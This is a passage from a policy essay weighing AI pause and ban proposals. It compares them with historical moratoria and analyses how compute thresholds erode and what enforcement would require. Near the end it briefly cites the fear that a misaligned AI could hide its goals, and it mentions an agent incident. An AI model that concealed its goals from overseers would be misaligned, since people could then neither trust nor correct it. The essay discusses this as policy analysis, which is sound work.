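A more practical worry is that a condition gives companies something to aim at. They could fund friendly research, announce that they had solved alignment and demand that governments lift the pause. They could also try to win public consent. Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let it build the technology. A permanent ban gives companies no such target, but legislators can repeal it, and the law would give them no standard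 for judging a company's claims when deciding whether to do so.

Ball said he could have lived with "never", which suggests that demanding a permanent ban might provoke less opposition than demanding a conditional pause. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet. Even if he had, it would probably have been because few people in Washington took the demand seriously.

### Which conditions anyone could check

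How well the charge fits depends on the group.

| Group | What would end the halt | Could anyone check it now? | Who would decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | Provable or guaranteed safety, and democratic control | No, because nobody has written the test | An international agency, one training run at a time |
| FLI | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Pollsters could measure both if somebody set the figures | Nobody named |
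| ControlAI | In the 2024 plan, at least twenty years and a new science of intelligence; in the British bill, nothing | Only the number of years | Parliament, in the case of the bill |
| MIRI | Suggested but not binding: a record of solved alignment problems, settled methods, controls on misuse and a single monitored project | Experts could judge the record | The United States and China together |

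The US bill's condition, a fully staffed department with published rules, is the easiest to check, but meeting it would show very little about whether the next model was safe. The conditions that bear most directly on safety are the hardest to check, so a vague condition is poor evidence of bad faith. When an interviewer pressed Meindertsma on PauseAI's condition, he admitted that he couldn't define it, which someone using it as a trick would be unlikely to do.

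The charge would be stronger if a group told its supporters one thing and the public another. PauseAI has said much the same to both, in da Rui and Fournes's appeal for funds and in its published proposals. Its short public demands leave out how the pause would end, which could mislead people, but its *FAQ* gives the conditions.

It would also be evidence of a disguised ban if a group tried to stop the research that could satisfy its own condition, or raised the bar whenever researchers came near it. No researcher has come near enough to show whether a group would raise the bar. MIRI is the most exposed on blocking research, because its treaty would restrict experiments that alignment researchers may need. But Scher and colleagues defend those restrictions openly, and MIRI's leaders want the halt to end eventually. Bostrom noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration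 although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a long delay, so if they are disguising anything, it is their intention to resume.

The charge is strongest when leaders give reasons that no safety result could answer. Tegmark closed his debate with Ball by saying that nobody could earn money once superintelligence existed, and that the inspiring future was one in which people kept AI as a tool. The objection about earnings would apply even to a perfectly safe superintelligence. But earlier in the debate he had said that building it safely in twenty years would be much better than sprinting to build it in three. He may hold both views, since someone can prefer a world without superintelligence and still accept building it if scientists trusted it and voters wanted it. Miotti has come closer to saying "never", but ControlAI openly asks for a prohibition, so the charge of disguise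 hardly applies to it.

A group could settle the matter by stating now what result would make it campaign to lift the ban. FLI could set numerical thresholds for its two conditions. PauseAI could choose between its two tests, though it might then lose some of the supporters who are united by the current wording.

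## What became of earlier temporary bans

Some earlier temporary bans became permanent, while scientists and governments lifted others. Critics who expect an AI pause to become permanent cite cases such as Germany's 2011 nuclear power moratorium, which led to a permanent ban. American officials lifted a ban on virus research but later replaced it with a stricter one.

| Halt | Stated term | What would end it | Who decided | Outcome |
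| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | No date, but a meeting early in 1975 | A better evaluation of the hazards, or ways to contain them | An international meeting of scientists | Most work allowed from February 1975, with safeguards |
| US funding for some virus research, 2014 | Under a year | A new policy | Federal officials | Ended in December 2017, when the policy was ready |
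| US funding for a wider range of such research, 2025 | New policy due in 120 days | "at least until" the policy was complete | The White House | Became a prohibition in July 2026 |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Review by 1990 | Three-quarters of the votes | Member governments | Still in force in October 2026, because members disagree about inspection and about whaling itself |
| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | Three months | The end of a safety review | The government and parliament | Parliament voted in June 2011 to close every reactor, after Fukushima turned opinion |
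| New US reactors, 1979 | No ban, only a halt in licensing | Regulators' review of an accident | The nuclear regulator | Licensing resumed in 1980, but high costs and weak demand kept companies from building |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | No end date, but easier to amend from 2048 | An amendment and a binding system for judging mining projects | Countries with votes under the Antarctic Treaty | Still in force |

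### Gene splicing and dangerous viruses

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with bacteria that cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics they didn't already resist, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The halt would last until researchers had "better evaluated" the hazards or found "adequate methods" of stopping the molecules from spreading.

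Many scientists protested the halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed that the research should go ahead under strict rules.

By 1975, nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that estimates of the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench up to airlocks and showers. For riskier work they wanted bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They still deferred a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from the most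 dangerous germs. Federal guidelines followed in 1976, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a germ more dangerous, often to learn how it might evolve. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). It would end when officials adopted a new policy. They expected two advisory bodies to need six months, and drafting the policy to take another three.

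The pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. In December 2017 the health department published a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day. Francis Collins, then head of NIH, said the agency had continued to fund some of these experiments throughout the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Some scientists still thought the work did more harm than good, while others were relieved and planned to resume it, as CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported.

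In May 2025, citing COVID-19, Donald Trump ordered officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research on any germ or toxin, in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The new policy was due in 120 days but took more than fourteen months, and it turned the suspension into a prohibition. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but it sets no criteria for ending the ban.

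Microbiologists object that the ban's definitions are too broad and will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban so far covers only federally funded work, though officials are considering rules for private research.

The temporary bans of 2014 and 2025 were each meant to last until officials finished a policy, and both times they did. But such a condition doesn't determine what the policy will be.

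### Whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling on behalf of its member governments, set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Under the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, members would assess the effects "by 1990 at the latest" and consider setting other limits. The date applied only to the review, so the limits would stay at zero unless members agreed to change them.

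The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the vote. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to agree on catch limits, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The commission's scientists then spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe limits where whales are plentiful. The members accepted it, which largely dealt with the scientific reason.

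But the members had also agreed not to lift the ban until they had an inspection scheme to stop whalers from exceeding catch limits. From 1994 they argued over how many observers to put on boats, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the chair proposed letting whaling resume only in countries' own waters for an initial period of perhaps five years. Some governments opposed any link between an inspection scheme and the end of the ban. Japan's proposal to lift the ban lost by 29 votes to 23 in 2005, and by 2006 the talks on inspection had reached an impasse.

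That June, *Another close call* reported, members voted 33 to 32 to declare the ban "no longer necessary", but changing the rule required a three-quarters majority.

Opinion among the commission's members has since moved toward keeping the moratorium. In 2018 members declared that the commission existed to conserve whales, and Japan announced that it would leave and resume commercial hunting in its own waters. In 2024 members voted 37 to 12 to support the moratorium, according to *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. At the 2026 meeting Antigua and Barbuda proposed a way to resume whaling, but *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reported that the proposal was no longer under consideration by the last day.

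The whaling ban is the best evidence for the critics, because it stayed in place after scientists did much of what the governments had asked of them. But many of these governments don't want whaling, and a ban that lasts because people still support it hasn't failed.

### German and American reactors

Three days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel put a three-month hold on a law that let German reactors run for longer. The seven oldest reactors had to shut down during a safety review. Germany's reactor safety experts found that its plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. A separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and at the end of June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government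 kept the last three open for only three and a half months past that deadline.

Germany's moratorium is a weaker example of a temporary ban becoming permanent than it looks. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the Fukushima accident. She also said at the start of the moratorium that things would not be the same after it as before. The three months gave her time to reverse the unpopular extension, and Germany went back to roughly the closing date it had planned in 2002.

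The US nuclear regulator stopped issuing new licences for about a year after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the country never banned nuclear power. Yet the regulator approved no new reactor construction from 1978 until 2012, when it approved four reactors. The owners of the two in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017, and the two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Utilities had begun cancelling orders well before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected. Stricter rules raised construction costs further. The case supports Scott Alexander's point that governments can stop things by making them annoying, though nobody can say how much of the gap in approvals was due to the rules.

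California's 1976 ban on new nuclear reactors is a closer comparison for a conditional prohibition. It was to last until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose permanently of high-level nuclear waste. Nearly fifty years later, the United States still had no permanent site for this waste. Wisconsin had a similar law, but legislators repealed it in 2016, before the condition was met. A ban that depends on somebody else solving a hard problem can therefore last for decades, but legislators can still repeal it.

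### A ban written to be reviewed

In 1988 the countries that govern Antarctica finished negotiating a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. Australia and France refused to bring it into force and pushed for a ban instead. The 1991 *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* forbids all mineral activity except scientific research.

The ban on Antarctic mining does not expire in 2048, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* explains, although many people think it does. Until then, the countries with votes can lift it only unanimously. After that, a majority can propose a change, provided it includes three-quarters of the countries that had votes in 1991. According to *Introducing the Protocol*, by ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups, the change takes effect only if three-quarters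 of the present voting countries ratify it, including every one of the 1991 group, so any one of those original countries could still block it.

Mining would also need a binding legal system with an agreed way to judge whether a project was acceptable. So the countries would have to write the test before lifting the ban, and critics want the same from PauseAI.

The drafters also added a way out, partly because the United States insisted on an easier review process. Under the treaty text that the Japanese government publishes as *The Antarctic Treaty*, if an amendment hasn't taken effect within three years of its adoption, any country may give notice and leave two years later. This discourages a few countries from blocking a change that most want, but a country that left could then mine outside the protocol's rules. Nobody will know how well this works until at least 2048.

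### What separates the bans that ended

Whether a temporary ban lasts depends more on what happens if nobody reaches a decision than on its deadline. Commercial whaling stays illegal unless three-quarters of the International Whaling Commission's members agree to lift the ban, so a determined minority can keep it indefinitely. Germany kept to the deadline of its nuclear moratorium and ended with a permanent phase-out, while the virus researchers paused for more than three times as long as planned and then resumed their work.

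A ban does not end just because somebody wants to resume, as Japan did with whaling and German power companies did with their reactors. At Asilomar, though, the people who wanted to resume also made the decision. In 2017, the department that funded gain-of-function research decided whether to resume it. Most members of the whaling commission have no whaling industry, so they lose almost nothing by waiting. A halt is easier to start when the people in charge lose little by waiting, but they also have less reason to end it.

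Narrow scope probably helped keep some bans temporary. Berg and colleagues deferred two kinds of experiment and left biologists plenty of other work, and the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. But Germany's moratorium also covered only its oldest reactors at first, and the country eventually closed all its reactors.

The clearest difference is that the gene-splicing halt and the 2014 pause both ended once people had written rules for doing the work, and nobody had to prove the work safe first.

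The table covers very few cases, and they are not a fair sample. Critics remember whaling and German reactors because the bans lasted, and scientists remember Asilomar because it went well. Bans that end on schedule attract little notice. The United States imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 and lifted it early. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes and let it fly again twenty months later. Counting the cases in the table therefore can't show how likely a ban on superintelligence is to become permanent.

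### How the AI proposals compare

The pause in the Sanders bill is most like the 2014 pause, because it ends when a government department finishes its rules. It would probably last longer than its sponsors expect. It could also end up like the 2025 suspension if the new department wrote rules that no company could meet.

FLI's two conditions, scientific agreement and public support, closely match the two disagreements over whaling. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was controllable, as the whaling commission's scientists agreed on safe catches, the ban would last as long as the public disliked the idea of building it. PauseAI requires guaranteed safety, a stricter standard than biologists had to meet in 1975 or 2017. The veto in its 2026 proposal would let a coalition of countries block deployment, much as a minority of members can block whaling.

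Either the United States or China could refuse to end MIRI's draft treaty, as either can with the Antarctic mining ban until 2048. A country that leaves the Antarctic protocol may mine, but leaving MIRI's treaty would not protect a country from action if it tried to build superintelligence.

None of these cases is much like AI financially. Commercial whaling was a small industry by 1982, and its defenders had little to offer other governments. The companies that want to build superintelligence are among the richest in the world, and many governments want their products. An AI ban, however it is worded, is therefore more likely to end early than the whaling ban was.

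## What keeping a ban in force for decades would require

An AI ban could also fail without anyone voting to end it, because the computing power it takes to train an AI of a given ability keeps falling. Whaling ships, by contrast, are as easy to spot now as they were in 1986. Governments could enforce a pause of a year or two by watching the largest data centres. To enforce a ban for several decades, they would also have to slow the research that makes large data centres unnecessary, or watch much smaller computers.

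### How a compute threshold wears out

Suppose a law forbids any training run above T operations because training a dangerous system takes that many today. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability by a factor of g every year, a developer will need only T/g operations next year and T/gᵗ after t years.

PauseAI and StopAI both set their training compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual estimate is that algorithmic progress divides the compute needed to reach a given capability by 3 each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations after ten years, which would take two days on a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. After twenty years it would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or three seconds on the same chip.

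The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by Ho and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. They counted only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and companies now use a lot of computation in later phases too.

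Estimates that include those phases are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gave a best guess of 10 for all training, with an 80 per cent chance that the value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave 16 or 60 for the period from 2023 to 2025, depending on the method, and a forecast of about 20 for the following year.

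| If g is | Operations after 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 10²² | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵ |

The last figure is far too low, because even a student's network for reading handwritten digits takes more than 10¹¹ operations to train. So g can't stay at 10 for twenty years, though it could stay there long enough to make a threshold useless.

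The price of running a model of fixed ability falls even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year according to *Efficiency vs Capability*. That drop also reflects cheaper chips, price cuts and extra training to make models cheaper to run, so it isn't a value for g.

The formula probably exaggerates how fast a threshold would decay under a real ban, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new methods at different sizes and found that, at 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the yearly gain at a factor of 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same.

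If governments stopped the large runs, progress might slow by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this possibility and the opposite one, in which researchers turn to making better use of small runs, as university labs already do. Nobody knows how much they would gain this way, because most of the money so far has gone into scaling up.

The highest estimates of g also measure how little computation a developer needs to match an ability that somebody else has already achieved. Part of this gain comes from training a small model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's ability with 3 per cent of the computation. Under a ban, developers would have no superintelligence to learn from but could still use the best existing models.

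Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, point out that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. A government watching for steady progress would get little warning of another jump like that.

### What the groups would do about it

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a lasting ban would require. Under their treaty, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into sites that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to complete a training run of 10²² FLOP, the largest the treaty allows without approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for any run.

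That margin depends on methods staying much as they are. At g = 3, a developer could in about four years do with 10²² operations what takes 10²⁴ today, and sixteen unmonitored chips could perform that many operations in a week. At g = 10, developers would reach that point in two years. The drafters calculate that, to keep up, inspectors would have to cut the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster to a third every year, which would bring it below a single chip within three years.

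They therefore want to stop the improvement itself. The treaty would restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. A technical body would classify each topic as banned or allowed under monitoring. It would also list the permitted training methods, so an inspector who found an unlisted one would have evidence of illegal research.

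In *The Closing Window* (2026), another MIRI paper, Peter Barnett argues that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for "more than a few months". He considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can unpublish a method. He adds that restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Governments would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. Running AI is much harder to control, because a model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a few.

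The number of chips matters too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements to slow AI, assumes that the world's stock of computing power doubles every six months. If inspectors kept missing 1 per cent of it, the hidden stock would be about a thousand times larger after five years. The treaty would let the United States and China limit yearly chip production, mainly to stop a country from stockpiling chips before withdrawing.

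PauseAI expects that companies will one day be able to train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on home computers. Its long-term policy says governments "should consider" limits on publishing training algorithms, on methods that make finished models run better, and on hardware, including quantum computers and photonic chips, which compute with light. These restrictions would be much wider than a pause on a few large training runs.

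StopAI would lower its compute limit instead. At g = 3, methods would take about 27 years to improve enough for its final limit of 10¹² operations to allow what its first limit did at the start. This is the best argument for so low a limit, though one that fell threefold a year would serve the same purpose and allow useful AI for much longer.

ControlAI would rely on the institutions in its 2024 plan. The plan lets people go on improving training methods themselves, so the threshold would still become less effective over time. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, accepts that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible "within a few years", and uses this as a reason to act quickly. This is also a problem for a plan meant to last at least twenty years. Comparing AI systems with remote workers, as the plan proposes, could identify a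 capable system trained with little computation, but only after its training.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes building the caps into AI chips, much as manufacturers build security features into phones. This approach might improve with time, because AI chips usually wear out or become obsolete after a few years, and manufacturers could put the controls into every replacement. Scher and colleagues think that making the controls secure against a hostile state would take another two to five years. But if gaming computers could one day train a dangerous system, they would need the controls too.

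### What it would cost

Under MIRI's draft treaty, countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues find a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI would be harder to keep secret than the bomb was, because much of the knowledge is already in private hands.

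PauseAI suggests that governments could ban publishing algorithms the way they ban illegal pornography. Enforcement would be similar, since both bans involve taking files off the internet. But a ban on algorithms would also restrict discussion, because mathematicians can hardly discuss an algorithm without describing it, whereas people can debate a law against certain pictures without showing them.

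Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly to avoid having to monitor everyone's computers. If methods kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor them all and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. The restrictions would instead apply to a few thousand or tens of thousands of specialists, who would have to accept interviews about their work. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects. Barnett adds that internet providers might have to look for traffic that suggests people are training a model together from many places.

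Before resorting to force, the treaty's members could impose sanctions on countries that refuse to take part and deny them the machines for making AI chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down since 1970. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence built by any one country would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty could not allow even one such failure.

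MIRI accepts these drawbacks most openly. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say parts of their treaty could help an authoritarian government. StopAI accepts the collapse of infrastructure if survival requires it. PauseAI lists limits on research as something to consider and says little about whom they would affect. Miotti writes about inspections, export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, but does not ask for limits on research. Aguirre stresses that companies could still innovate and profit, and FLI's one-sentence Statement doesn't mention enforcement.

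### Accidents or lost jobs

Governments would keep such controls in place only if people continued to want them. Philosophers have begun to argue about where lasting support could come from. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne worry that safety work makes a ban less likely, because preventing small accidents also prevents the warnings that would alarm the public. They suggest letting accidents happen and using one to win a ban.

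Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, reply that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary. They also doubt that such accidents would lead to a ban. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. There may be no warning at all if a misaligned AI hides its goals, as Kokotajlo fears.

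The OpenAI incident of July 2026 counts somewhat against their second doubt. Sanders and Casar announced their bill less than two months later, although the agents had killed nobody. But frightened legislators can lose interest long before a ban of several decades ends.

Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unemployment will build support for a ban. If AI took many jobs quickly, workers in different countries would see that they shared a problem, and unions could demand a worldwide ban. If it took jobs slowly, governments could buy off discontented workers, and people who lost their jobs might blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore make the strange suggestion that people who want a ban might, for now, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

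The paper admits that speeding up automation to provoke a backlash is ethically dubious. Mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power, raise international tension and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. Campaigners who had helped to speed up automation could hardly lead the workers against it, so one group would have to speed it up while another organised the backlash. The plan might fail if the public found out, and it has already been published in a journal. PauseAI and StopAI already talk about jobs, and they can do so without making unemployment worse.

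Who supported a ban would also affect how long it lasted. Workers who had won a ban to protect their jobs would have no reason to lift it when researchers solved alignment, since a perfectly safe AI could still replace them. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a workers' movement might even want to stop alignment research, because that research leads towards the systems workers fear. They hope unions would learn to distinguish it from work on capabilities. They would much prefer reliable alignment to a permanent ban.

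### An end date or permanence

If research restrictions worked perfectly, g would be 1 and the threshold would never have to fall. A twenty-year ban could work despite some leakage. Suppose that secret or permitted work still improved efficiency by 20 per cent a year. In twenty years, the computation needed for a given ability would fall about 38-fold, from 10²⁵ to roughly 2.6 × 10²³ operations, which is still a large training run. After a century it would have fallen about 80-million-fold, and a single present-day chip could finish the run in two minutes.

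A permanent ban therefore requires either an almost complete and endless stop to the research or limits that eventually reach people's homes. People who say "never" have a strong practical reason to plan for a ban that will one day stop working. They can keep their goal, because someone who thinks AGI would kill everybody should still want the extra decades. But StopAI would have to explain what people should do with that time. It currently says that nobody can ever make AGI safe, which leaves them little to work on.

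For people who say "not yet", the decay means that alignment researchers would have to succeed before enforcement failed. Bourgon estimates that a halt could last ten or twenty years, which would give them fairly little time. Aguirre would leave the decision to build more powerful systems to "humanity as a whole", once people understood the science and could govern the result. If that took fifty years, governments would have to keep tightening the controls throughout.

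Decades of tightening could also make a temporary ban permanent. Matthew Barnett expects governments to avoid lifting a ban for fear of a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and they would have more reason to fear one the more methods and chips they had held back.

Scher and colleagues foresee another way the ban could end. Leaders may come to suspect that a secret project is about to build superintelligence despite the treaty, and have to choose between trusting the inspectors and building it first. If they chose to build it, the ban would end even if no one had shown that superintelligence was safe or asked the public.
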